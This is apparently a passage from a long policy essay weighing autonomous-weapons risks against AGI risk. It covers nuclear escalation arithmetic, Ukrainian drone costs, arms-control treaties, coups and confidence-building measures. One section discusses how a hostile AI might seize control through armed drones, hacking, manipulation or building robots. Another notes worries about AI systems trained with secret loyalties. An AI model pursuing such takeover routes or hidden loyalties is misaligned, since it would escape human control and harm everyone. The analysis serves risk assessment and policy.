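Aguirre argued that better machines might not help. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a weapon it can predict. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable and faster to react. When two such forces meet, people may be unable to foresee what happens or to step in. This partly answers Bogosian's point about competence, because a machine that rarely makes mistakes in tests can still do something unexpected against an opponent built to surprise it.

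The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence from actual clashes. Bogosian said that people had a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology and that someone should examine the studies Aguirre cited. Aguirre agreed that the record was poor and took it as a reason for caution.

### The nuclear sums

Aguirre then estimated how many deaths autonomous weapons could cause in the worst case, by making nuclear war more likely. He cited estimates that the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades was between 0.5% and 20%, and he assumed that such a war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. He supposed that autonomous weapons would raise the chance by a tenth, for instance from 10% to 11%. That would add between 500,000 and about 140 million expected deaths, though he gave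 the upper figure as 150 million.

He compared this with the soldiers that machines would save. Suppose that a war fought by people kills S soldiers and has a chance p of growing into a nuclear war that kills N people. Machines save the soldiers but raise the chance to q. Then:

expected deaths with soldiers = S + pN

expected deaths with machines = qN

extra deaths caused by using machines = (q − p)N − S

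Autonomous weapons would cause more deaths than they prevent if the increase in the chance of nuclear war, multiplied by the number of people such a war would kill, exceeded the number of soldiers saved. Aguirre put the number of soldiers saved at tens of thousands at most. If the weapons saved 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an increase of one in 20,000 in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit.

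Bogosian replied that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and that if automation cut those deaths by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He admitted that a 10% rise in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh that benefit, but he thought 10% was too pessimistic. The table compares his figure with Aguirre's range and includes a middle case that Bogosian also proposed.

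| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Extra expected deaths if the chance rises by a tenth | Rise that would cancel 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

At the low end of Aguirre's range, autonomous weapons would save slightly more lives than would be lost, as Bogosian argued. In the middle case, 60 times as many lives would be lost as saved, and the weapons would save lives on balance only if the rise in risk were tiny. After working through the middle case in the comments, Bogosian conceded that the risk of escalation to nuclear war was "much more important than some of these direct impacts".

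Both men chose the tenth and the quarter to show what would follow, without evidence for either figure. The more important assumption is that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. Bogosian had argued that clashes might escalate less often if fewer people died in them. If he were right, and the risk of nuclear war fell by a tenth, the weapons would save 40 million expected lives in the middle case, in addition to the soldiers' lives. The debate therefore depends on whether these weapons raise or lower the chance of a great-power war, and a very small change either way would decide it.

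For people who care mostly about extinction, the harm also depends on how likely a nuclear war is to end humanity. In the middle case, a rise of a tenth means one percentage point more risk of nuclear war. In the previous section's invented comparison, autonomous weapons matched AGI if they added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which would require one nuclear war in ten to end humanity. Maas and colleagues cite analyses in which humanity would probably survive even if more than 99.99% of people died, and others who reply that a slow collapse could follow or that whatever society recovered would have much worse prospects. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, autonomous weapons would count for a hundredth as much as AGI risk in that comparison. An effective altruist could therefore accept all of Aguirre's calculations and still put AGI first.

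### Is the danger autonomous weapons, or AI near nuclear weapons?

Asked about other ways in which autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, Aguirre said that his intuition, at least for the medium term, was that they would do so mainly by escalating a conflict into nuclear war, unless they could copy themselves. Maas and colleagues reached a similar view from the other side, judging swarms unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves and the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous. They described six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

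- A government could let AI authorise a launch or choose the targets.
- AI could speed up a conflict so much that leaders have little time to think. Leaders might also rush because they believe that a rival's AI is faster than it is.
- AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as power grids and intelligence networks.
- People could use AI to spread false information during a crisis.
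- Hackers could use AI to attack nuclear command systems, or a government could mistake an attack on its other forces for one.
- Better surveillance, for example by autonomous vessels that follow submarines, could make a state fear that it was about to lose its ability to strike back.

Few governments seem to want to automate nuclear launches. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system that could launch missiles semi-automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin broke down, though a few human operators remained. According to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping have since publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

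Hardly any of the six scenarios requires an autonomous weapon. Even a vessel that follows submarines can alarm their owner without being armed. Aguirre deliberately set aside military AI that helps with strategy or finds targets for people, so his argument covers only a small part of this list. A researcher who found his nuclear calculation convincing might reasonably decide to study military AI in general. Maas and his co-authors call their scenarios hypothetical and give no probabilities, so they can't say how much each one adds to the risk.

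### Robots that obey one ruler

The calculations also leave out what a government could do to its own people. A commenter on Bogosian's first post imagined a president who loses an election but still controls an army of robots. Human soldiers would probably refuse to keep the president in power, but the robots would obey. Another commenter noted that nonviolent movements often succeed by persuading members of the regime to change sides, which robots won't do.

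Bogosian at first thought this too speculative to plan for. He said governments already outgun rebels and need the population's cooperation, which robots are bad at winning. By 2019 he took it more seriously. Soldiers had recently helped to bring down governments in Sudan and Bolivia, and he advised people worried about AI weapons to pay less attention to accidents and more to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. He thought the weapons were as likely to make fragile states more stable as to make governments more autocratic, but the possible harm seemed to him greater than the possible benefit.

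Repression is the harm in this debate closest to the AI-enabled power grabs that 80,000 Hours now worries about. A commenter under Aguirre's post thought that a lasting worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, and about as likely as some of the others that people worry about. If so, autonomous weapons could contribute to an existential catastrophe without any nuclear war. But the commenter acknowledged that this might be a better argument for working on surveillance or global governance than on weapons.

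### What the war in Ukraine has tested

Bogosian and Aguirre were writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where cheap drones now kill soldiers in very large numbers. Founders Pledge went back to Aguirre's $400 in 2026 and wrote that Ukraine's drones were "almost there", since they could evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. Other figures vary enormously, depending on what they include:

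| Cost per Russian soldier killed | Who gave the figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $878 | Brovdi, March 2026 | Matériel only |
| $3,032 | Ukraine's Defence Ministry | Average from a module in its battle-management system |
| About $20,000 | A drone unit commander, 2024 | The unit's whole budget for a year |

Three estimates of what it costs to kill a soldier with a drone come from people with an interest in making drones look like good value. Brovdi, a Ukrainian drone commander, gave The Economist a figure of $878, as Mazurenko reported in *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026). Euromaidan Press put the cost at $3,032 in *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000*. Business Insider cited an officer who said that $100 million would pay for 5,000 lethal strikes, or $20,000 each, and who wanted to persuade the US to keep sending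 aid.

Brovdi said that "a whole machine must work" behind each pilot who makes a kill, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. The article describes some of his totals as soldiers killed or incapacitated. If a cost figure counts the badly wounded as well as the dead, the cost per death is higher than that figure.

Ukraine's experience differs from Aguirre's estimate in two bigger ways. His drones fly themselves, and the point of his calculation was that a few people could launch thousands. The Ukrainian drones behind these figures mostly seem to have pilots, so they aren't autonomous weapons, and this makes Ukraine's experience look too favourable to his estimate. His victims are also unprepared people in a city, while Russian soldiers expect drones and take precautions, which probably makes them harder to kill. This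 second difference makes Ukraine's experience look too unfavourable to his estimate.

The figures can still be used to check Aguirre's inputs. DroneXL (2026) puts the cost of Ukraine's drones at a few hundred dollars each. At $878 a kill, that is roughly two to four drones per death, which is close to Aguirre's two. His price of $100 a drone looks too low for now. TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones* estimates that the cost of hitting or killing a soldier fell from about $1,650 in 2024 to between $878 and $1,000 in 2026, and that it would reach $270–400 by 2030 if the trend continued. The author calls that an aggressive scenario, because armies respond with jamming, nets and better dispersal. Bogosian made a similar point about defences, but the cost still fell by at least a third in those two years.

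The war in Ukraine has not shown that drones are weapons of mass destruction in Aguirre's sense. According to Charter 97, Brovdi claims that his forces kill 337 Russian soldiers a day. At that rate, his large military organisation would take about ten months to kill 100,000 people, whereas Aguirre was describing one attack by very few people.

Bogosian was wrong to doubt that small killer drones would be useful, at least when people fly them. It may soon become clear whether autonomous ones are useful too. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires, which would be very close to the weapon in FLI's film.

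His hope that machines would take soldiers' places among the dead has not come true there either. Both armies have used a great many drones but kept sending soldiers to the front. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that most of the fighting was between the two sides' drone units and not their infantry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet Brovdi's figure amounts to about 120,000 Russian deaths a year, more than the 87,000 Bogosian counted for all the world's state conflicts. By late October, ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) put Russian casualties from attack drones at 302,000 since January, a total that probably includes the wounded. These are claims by one side, and without drones artillery might have killed many of the same people.

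Nobody can test the nuclear argument in this way. Russia has fought Ukraine for more than four years without using a nuclear weapon, which is mildly reassuring, but one war can't show whether the risk has risen from 10% to 11% or whether drones make wars more frequent.

For killings away from the battlefield, Founders Pledge turned to forecasts on Metaculus. Its earlier report cited the site's forecast of the chance that someone would carry out an assassination with an autonomous weapon by 2025. That question resolved "no" in January 2025, which fits Bogosian's view that assassins have easier methods. In 2026, forecasters on the site gave a 75% chance that slaughterbots would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. The two questions cover different events, so the first result is weak evidence about the second. Fifty deaths would be a two-thousandth of the toll in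 the attack that Aguirre described.

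## Would limiting autonomous weapons also reduce AGI risk?

Aguirre thought limiting autonomous weapons would also make AGI safer. This was the first of his three reasons for effective altruists to care about autonomous weapons, ahead of mass killing and nuclear escalation. If he was right, the two causes are not the rivals for money that they have appeared to be so far in this comparison.

Limiting autonomous weapons could change the ranking even if it reduced AGI risk only a little. In the invented comparison above, $10 million spent on AGI risk removed 0.1% of that risk. Suppose that $10 million spent on campaigning raised the chance of a good treaty on autonomous weapons by two percentage points. The campaign would then reduce AGI risk as much as the direct work if the treaty cut that risk by 5%, because 2% of 5% is 0.1%. If the money raised the chance by ten points, a cut of 1% would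 be enough. Counting future generations does not change this comparison, because it multiplies the value of both options equally.

Even so, 5% is a lot to expect from an agreement about drones, and plausible only if there is a fairly direct route from the weapons to AGI.

### A rehearsal for governing AGI

Aguirre called the governance of autonomous weapons a dry run for governing AGI. An episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, with the weapons expert Paul Scharre, explored the same idea. Aguirre listed seven parallels:

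- A race is both natural and dangerous.
- Armed forces may get involved in AGI and are bound to be involved in weapons.
- National governments are likely to get involved in AGI and, again, are bound to be involved in weapons.
- Secrecy is likely, as is information that is dangerous to share.
- There are serious ethical questions, including who is responsible when a machine does wrong.
- People may be unable to predict or control what the systems do.
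- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

Most of these would also fit nuclear weapons or hacking tools, but the last two are more specific to AI. An early autonomous weapon might mistake a bus for a tank, while a later one might pursue its targets so well that nobody could stop it. People who worry about AGI expect a similar change, from systems that make silly mistakes to systems that are very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

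Aguirre also described a dilemma that AGI researchers would recognise. A weapon that can refuse illegal orders can also refuse legal ones, so its owners may lose control of it, but a weapon that can't refuse removes the check that a soldier's conscience provides. He suspected that building a weapon that reliably obeyed the laws of war might be as hard as building AGI.

His main argument, though, was that institutions were unlikely to develop methods for governing AGI quickly or from nowhere. Those methods might grow out of bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, or out of EU regulation, but such bodies tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier. An AGI race would be worst where military power was at stake, so somebody had to practise on a military problem. Autonomous weapons seemed the easiest one because they were unpopular with the public and few companies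 were making money from them. When FLI polled AI researchers on a set of proposed principles, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got the most support.

In his comments on Aguirre's post, Bogosian suggested that it would be easier to start with an agreement on civilian AI or supercomputing than on autonomous weapons, and that agreement on weapons would get harder as they became more useful in battle. Aguirre answered that such an easy agreement might not be worth much, because the point was to show that states could agree on something their armed forces cared about. His answer is reasonable, but Bogosian's prediction looks more plausible after several years of drone warfare in Ukraine.

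Another commenter objected that Aguirre had written as if states might avoid a race once they recognised that cooperation served them all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced, so recognising the shared interest isn't enough. The sides also need some way to make their promises binding. Aguirre accepted that he had put the point badly.

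Arms control agreements are usually enforced through inspection, which would be quite different for autonomous weapons and AGI. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the computer inside the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in swarms, performs 100 trillion operations a second. The US restricted exports of chips that perform more than 4,800 trillion, 48 times as many. AGI developers, by contrast, train their most capable models in huge data centres, which inspectors could in principle find and count. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore teach inspectors rather little about policing AGI, and a failure to verify limits on drones would not show that limits on AGI were hopeless.

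Even successful limits on autonomous weapons would be less useful as practice for governing AGI if armies don't build it. One reader told Aguirre there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from people doing science and engineering or selling profitable services, and that treaties about warfare didn't seem the right tool for that. Aguirre agreed that this was quite possible. In that case, he said, the work on weapons would set less of a precedent and bodies such as the OECD would matter more, but since nobody knew, it made sense to plan for several futures. This is a large concession because companies still build the most capable models in 2026, though governments could well take a closer interest as those models become more useful in war.

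### Which earlier ban is the right comparison?

The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans landmines, already prohibits one simple kind of autonomous weapon, since a mine explodes without anyone deciding to attack a particular person. Bogosian asked whether the treaty had taught the world much about coordinating on AGI. "I don't know. Maybe," he wrote, and he thought it deserved more study.

Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better analogy, and that the world had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, though he didn't say what. One encouraging lesson is that the convention helped make a class of weapon disreputable while leaving civilian biology free to grow. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. The landmine ban is weak in a different way, because the US, Russia and China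 never joined. An AGI treaty with either defect could be worse than no treaty, because the states that kept their promises would fall behind the ones that didn't.

As precedents, these treaties may make it easier to persuade governments that a technology should have limits, but neither gives negotiators a tested way to hold rival great powers to an agreement when cheating would bring a decisive advantage.

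### Would a ban lose a testing ground?

In 2017, Bogosian used the rehearsal argument to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. He thought demands for safety and reliability would be strictest for machines built to kill, because ethics panels and international watchdogs would be monitoring them. Armed forces could therefore help develop standards that engineers would later apply to other AI systems, and a ban would forgo that opportunity. In 2020 he added that effective altruists should want to lay the groundwork for developing AGI safely, not for banning it.

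Aguirre answered that nobody was proposing to ban everything, so armies could still practise with defensive and non-lethal machines. He added that courts would provide other chances to work out which grave decisions people should delegate. This meets the objection fairly well, since missile defences have to be reliable too.

A larger problem is that the testing may be less strict than Bogosian expected. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, found large gaps in current policy. The main US directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review after a substantial update to a system's software, but it doesn't define "substantial" or specify how often to retest a model that keeps learning. British guidance from 2024 is better because it proposes outside audits and certified operators,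 but it isn't binding.

They worry about testing because AI models often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained or tuned in, sometimes because of differences that people would think irrelevant. If engineers trained a weapon on data from many climates but tested and adjusted it only in temperate Europe, it could recognise targets less reliably in the tropics, and nobody would know until a war there. Civilian developers struggle with the same problem, so solving it for weapons could help elsewhere.

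The 2025 paper proposed a voluntary group of states that would keep revising shared test standards as the technology changed, rather than a general ban or a fixed treaty. Such a group would arguably be a closer rehearsal for AGI than a ban, since AGI developers and governments also need agreed tests for systems that change every few months. But it would have little enforcement, and a state could leave whenever a test became inconvenient.

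### Could a weak treaty do harm?

In August 2017, Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts signed an open letter to the UN about autonomous weapons. The same day, Zach Freitas-Groff, an effective altruist who had come to see AGI as one of the world's most pressing problems, wrote a blog post, *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* (2017). He feared that the UN would reject a ban and adopt an "overly weak" measure, leaving the world as unprepared for killer AI as it had been for nuclear weapons, and he wondered whether a mass movement could prevent this. He thought it might make sense to support groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots immediately and hold off on a movement about AGI, where there was more uncertainty.

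His worry was about leaving people unprotected, but it also counts against the argument that a weapons treaty would be a rehearsal for controlling AI. States might learn from a hollow treaty only how to look as if they were controlling it. The obvious example is a rule that a human must stay "in the loop", meaning that a person has some part in each decision to attack. A reader of Aguirre's post imagined a man in an office who clicks "confirm" every time without understanding the trade-offs the software has made. By 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought this was already happening, as militaries stretched "in the loop" from hands-on remote control to someone pressing a "go" button with little idea of why the machine had chosen the target. Companies could just as easily meet a similar rule for AGI without giving people real control.

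The same reader thought a treaty might use up goodwill that the world would need later for AGI, because AI companies would resist the next rule if a pointless one had cost them a lot. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill was limited, and expected each agreement to make the next easier. Neither had evidence. Either outcome is probably possible, depending on whether the first agreement works, so an advocate who wants a precedent for AGI should care a great deal about the quality of the treaty.

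The earlier calculation can include the risk of a hollow treaty. Suppose again that $10 million raises the chance of a good treaty by two points and that the treaty would cut AGI risk by 5%. If the money also adds a five-point chance of a hollow treaty that raises AGI risk by 1%, the expected reduction in risk falls by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the hollow treaty raises AGI risk by 2%, the expected reduction is zero. In November 2026, states agreed to two more years of talks, which is neither a good precedent nor clearly a bad one.

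### Would a weapons race speed up AGI?

Aguirre thought that rivalry between the US and China was feeding talk of a general AI arms race, which could spread from weapons to AGI. He argued that countries that feared coming second would neglect safety, and that a treaty on weapons would set an example of how to avoid a race.

Bogosian thought weapons were too small a part of AI for limits on them to reduce AGI risk much. AGI would have so many uses that restricting one or two would make little difference, and since military power depends on economic power, countries would compete to build it anyway. Armies also didn't lead the field, as far as anyone could tell. Universities and technology companies did the best research, and armies were trying to adapt it. By 2019 he accepted that an arms race in AI would probably raise the risk from AGI, though he also thought it might bring useful technology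 sooner.

A commenter, Lee Sharkey, pointed out that people confuse countries' race to field better weapons with their race to be first to AGI. The confusion matters because a drone with a small chip and a specialised model doesn't require a larger data centre, and money spent on it might even come out of budgets for more general AI. On this evidence, a ban on slaughterbots would do very little to slow AGI.

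The connection is much closer for software that advises commanders. The 2025 paper lists Defense Llama, a language model that the company Scale AI adapted for US military use, and ChatBIT, a Chinese army counterpart. Such tools build on the same kind of general model that companies are trying to turn into AGI. If generals come to depend on them, governments will have a strong reason to pay for better ones and perhaps to hurry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that adapting these models for military use encourages premature deployment, especially in secret. Aguirre's argument doesn't cover such software, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further and propose a ban on "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers.

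### Damage to open research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues started from a different concern, how the weapons could affect AI research. They expected autonomous weapons to become central to national defence, possibly within five to ten years of 2024. They thought governments would then treat machine learning as a defence technology, restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with, and draw universities into military projects.

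The US had already refused visas to some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for working on AI weapons. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues cited the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the US expelled during the early Cold War and who went on to found China's rocket programme. They thought that restrictions on AI would be just as self-defeating, since the software is freely available and the weapons run on ordinary chips. In 2025 they also warned that under the laws of war, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, and that nobody has settled what this means for a university laboratory or a company's servers when an army uses their models.

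In 2017, Bogosian dismissed the fear of secrecy by saying that navies don't make cruise liners less safe by keeping warship designs secret. The comparison doesn't hold if the civilian and military versions of a technology are nearly the same, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues say they are for modern AI.

It isn't clear, though, whether less open research would raise or lower AGI risk. Secrecy stops researchers from sharing ways to make AI safe, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* points out that it also stops rival teams from sharing ways to make AI more powerful, so progress on both slows. Bogosian cited a mathematical model of an AI race in which teams took fewer risks when they didn't know how capable their rivals were, because a team is most tempted to skimp on safety when it can see that a rival is almost level.

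The papers on open research partly conflict with the case for AGI regulation. They argue that governments should leave basic AI research alone, and they warn that public anger about autonomous weapons will lead to limits on AI in general. Many people worried about AGI want some limits of that kind, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could welcome them. So even if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that an arms race would close off research, that is a reason to oppose autonomous weapons mainly for people who value open research for its own sake or think safety depends on it.

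### Could a hostile AI use the weapons?

In 2017 Freitas-Groff thought that keeping lethal weapons away from an AI smarter than people was "a really, really big deal". Bogosian disagreed, arguing that a superintelligent system would have many other ways to take control, such as manipulating people, hacking computers, developing biological weapons or nanotechnology, or building its own robots. He said that making the world harder to conquer was not a common strategy in AI safety, because people assumed that little would stop such a system once it reached the internet.

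Soon afterwards, a commenter who seems to have been Freitas-Groff told Bogosian that he had moved somewhat away from his original position, partly because of the replies he had received.

Bogosian's argument is convincing for a system far more capable than all of humanity, but weaker for one that is only a bit better than people at planning or hacking. Building robots in secret takes factories, materials and time, and people may notice. Taking over a large existing force of armed drones would avoid these problems. How much existing weapons matter therefore depends on how capable an AI system is when it first tries to seize control, and on whether it has time to improve before anyone reacts.

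A treaty would still be a weak defence. Armies would keep remotely controlled drones, and Bogosian thought these were probably easier to hack than autonomous ones, because an intruder could take one over through the channel that sends its orders. He also noted that hackers can already do terrible things with existing weapons, for instance by changing the target coordinates in a guided bomb. Better computer security would protect against all these attacks, whether or not the weapon chose its own targets.

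Someone else in the discussion worried more that military AI might eventually plan whole wars, control every unit a country has, run its nuclear early-warning system, design new weapons and carry out cyberattacks. They considered autonomous weapons the lowest and safest layer of military AI. An AI system that already commanded a country's forces would not need to steal them. As with the arms race, most of the danger comes from things a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover.

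### Armies that need few people's consent

The case for limiting autonomous weapons is stronger if a human, rather than an AGI, is the one seizing power. Commenters on Bogosian's post feared that robots would obey orders that soldiers might refuse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president who refuses to leave office needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only 11%. If robots replace most of the chain of command and the president needs just two people, the chance that both obey is 64%. Real officers watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but the chance that everyone obeys still rises as fewer people are needed.

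Bogosian replied that governments already outgun rebels, but as another commenter pointed out, even a fighter jet needs pilots, mechanics and others who can refuse. Bogosian also argued that machines able to organise and lead large formations would probably have general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. The reply was that many narrow machines could do the job together without any of them understanding what it was for. Armies already work a little like this, as Bogosian had said of his artillery unit.

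Geoffrey Miller, one of the commenters, suggested giving every citizen a cryptographic key to vote on who controlled the robots. He added that a majority could then turn the robots on a minority, unless the machines also had rules protecting basic rights. Bogosian later supported a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons must be programmed not to target their own country's people. That rule would be worth having, but a would-be dictator might be in charge of the people who write the software.

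Simmons-Edler and colleagues made the same point briefly in 2024, calling weapons that replace troops on the ground a threat to representative government unless careful safeguards exist. In 2025 80,000 Hours wrote about AI-enabled power grabs and named militaries among those who might use AI to gain and keep extraordinary power. It was particularly worried that developers would give an AI system secret loyalties, training it to seem to serve the public while it worked for someone else. Because so few people worked on power grabs, 80,000 Hours thought it might be even more important for more people to work on them than on AI takeover. The announcement did not mention robot armies, but secret loyalties would be most dangerous in a system that controlled weapons, so a researcher who shares this concern has a reason to care who commands those weapons.

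This may be the best argument that limits on autonomous weapons would reduce AGI risk, because a rule requiring human control would deny the plotter weapons that can attack without a person's approval. Under such a rule, a ruler who wants to shoot ten thousand protesters needs many people willing to approve attacks, or a few willing to do so repeatedly.

How much a treaty would help depends on its wording. The CCW covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not riots and similar unrest, so a new protocol under it would not ordinarily stop a government from using these weapons on demonstrators. The landmine and biological weapons treaties go further, since their members promise never to produce or keep the weapons. Coup plotters might break such a promise, but they would have to assemble the arsenal first, which would give others time to notice. Campaigners who care about coups therefore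 have reason to prefer a ban on possession to limits on use in war.

A treaty also wouldn't restrict surveillance software or software that runs a ministry without civil servants, which a dictator could find just as useful. Autonomous weapons matter most when someone takes power by force, and a leader who already controls a loyal police force or can win elections with the help of AI doesn't need them.

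### Does opposing the military cost influence?

In the last note to his post, Aguirre reported that he had also heard people, whom he didn't name, argue that work on weapons gets in the way of work on AGI. They said that if researchers campaigned against autonomous weapons, the US military and government would see them as hostile and stop listening to them on other matters.

Rules for AGI may depend on a small number of national security officials, who will probably prefer advisers they trust. Some of these officials work for departments that want autonomous weapons. A funder might decide that backing a weapons treaty with poor prospects isn't worth the risk of losing access to these officials, especially if it thinks AGI is thousands of times more important.

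Aguirre called the argument "terribly misguided". He thought that limits on autonomous weapons served American security, and that officials failed to see this because they heard too little from the people who understood AI best. He also said that views varied within the government and the armed forces, so one office might resent the campaign while another welcomed it.

His note is good evidence that somebody made the argument, but not that many people believed it or that any funder acted on it. He gave no examples for or against it, such as an official who had shut out a campaigner or an official who had changed policy after listening to one. The reasoning is plausible, and it would apply more to a group that depends on private meetings in Washington than to one like FLI, which often appeals to the public.

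Campaigning could also affect advocates' influence over AI researchers. A commenter on Freitas-Groff's post warned that a public movement could make enemies in the AI field. Freitas-Groff replied that public and official pressure would probably do more good than harm, even if it angered some researchers. That danger seems smaller for autonomous weapons, since so many researchers opposed them. Someone cited a survey that had found AI researchers more willing to work with the US Department of Defense than public debate suggested, but Aguirre replied that few people had responded and that the survey had not asked about autonomous weapons.

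Another reader of Aguirre's post was more worried about FLI's credibility. The reader argued that governments and companies would trust people to design rules for AGI only if they had shown good judgment about which problems needed rules. If FLI used dramatic films to push for a bad treaty, it would damage the reputation of everyone who worked on AGI risk. Aguirre pointed to biotechnology, which he thought was better off for not having a reputation for making horrifying weapons. His example supports treaties in general, but the reader had asked about the quality of this one.

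The 2025 paper suggests that the choice between access and criticism isn't always stark. One of its five co-authors, Paul Lushenko, works at the US Army War College, and he and his co-authors called for binding bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on AI commanders. They also reported that armed forces around the world were worried about their own lack of AI expertise. This doesn't prove that officials would be as friendly to someone who wanted to outlaw a weapon they were already buying. Lushenko and his co-authors asked for something much easier to accept, and they presented it as a way to make military AI work better.

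## Is a treaty the right thing to fund?

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, argued in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), posted on the EA Forum, that donors should fund work to reduce the risks from autonomous weapons, but not efforts to secure a legally binding ban. He wanted them to fund research on strategic risk, meaning the risk that military AI makes nuclear war, or war between major powers, more likely. He also recommended confidence-building measures, which are limited steps between rival states, such as a hotline or a shared code of conduct, that lower the chance of misreading and escalation.

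### Why Ruhl wanted money but no ban

Ruhl called autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" because he expected them to make other dangers worse. Like Aguirre and Maas, he worried about faster decisions, accidents and an arms race. He went further and asked which remedies a donor should fund.

In the summary that Founders Pledge published, he gave three reasons why the issue was neglected despite all the publicity about killer robots:

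- The largest organisations mostly work on humanitarian harm, which leaves strategic threats with little attention.
- Few people study subjects such as automation bias (trusting a machine too much) or stability between nuclear powers, and they receive even less money.
- The remedy that most advocates want, a treaty, is not the most tractable one.

Whether a treaty would work is a question of tractability. It bears on neglect only indirectly, because if most existing effort goes into something that won't work, less useful work is being done than the publicity suggests. Someone could agree that hardly anyone studied strategic risk and still think a treaty was worth funding.

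Some evidence supports the claim about money. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1–4 million a year to backchannel (or Track II) diplomacy involving the US, in which former officials and experts from rival countries talk more freely than their governments can. Founders Pledge raises money for this work, so it has an interest in showing that the field is short of funds. But the estimate also covers nuclear weapons and many other subjects, so the amount for autonomous weapons must be smaller.

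Ruhl advised donors to focus on strategic risks, including the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability. He also advised them to start with the states most likely to build and use such systems, perhaps through talks between two of them, before trying to include as many countries as possible. That order suits the kind of harm he had in mind, because a war between the US and China depends mainly on two governments, and the signatures of 100 others would do little to prevent it.

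Researchers elsewhere had similar doubts about a general ban. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, argued that the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons could not cover all the risks of military AI, whatever their outcome. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is more favourable to prohibitions, arguing that states could prohibit some uses of AI if everyone knew exactly which uses were banned and could check that others were complying.

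Both conditions are hard to meet. Ruhl thought the line between automated and autonomous systems was blurry, and an old missile-defence gun that fires by itself could be called either. Inspectors could check a limit on a drone's size or payload, but they could not see whether a software update let it choose its own targets. These objections apply most strongly to a total ban. Campaigners want to prohibit only some autonomous weapons, so their treaty might need to define only the worst ones precisely.

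### How a confidence-building measure works

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had proposed such measures for military AI before Ruhl did. CNAS (2021) said the measures build on all countries' interest in preventing inadvertent war. It called them "not a panacea", but said they could set standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI systems. The classic example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies gave up no weapons but promised to keep clear of each other's ships and not to simulate attacks on them.

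In 2023 Founders Pledge paid CNAS to explore an equivalent for uncrewed systems, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the workshop that followed. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution ran an exercise set in 2030, in which China is holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The US sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of autonomous craft. Groups of participants imagined how the crisis would develop, depending on which measures the two governments had agreed beforehand.

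Suppose that in this crisis a Chinese drone boat heads straight for an American destroyer. The measures on the workshop's agenda would work roughly like this:

1. Before any crisis, the two governments agree on normal behaviour. They might require drones to keep a certain distance from crewed ships, to signal when they are operating autonomously, and to stay out of particular areas. Each might also promise that its armed drones will return fire but never shoot first.
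2. In ordinary times, each navy watches whether the other keeps to these rules. It can do so with its own radar and cameras, without inspecting anyone's software.
3. When the drone boat breaks the rules, the captain knows that something unusual is happening, and officers use a hotline to ask about it.
4. The Chinese side says that the boat has malfunctioned, and the captain has some reason to believe this if China has kept the rules until now.
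5. Afterwards the two sides share what they learned about the accident and change the rules if necessary.

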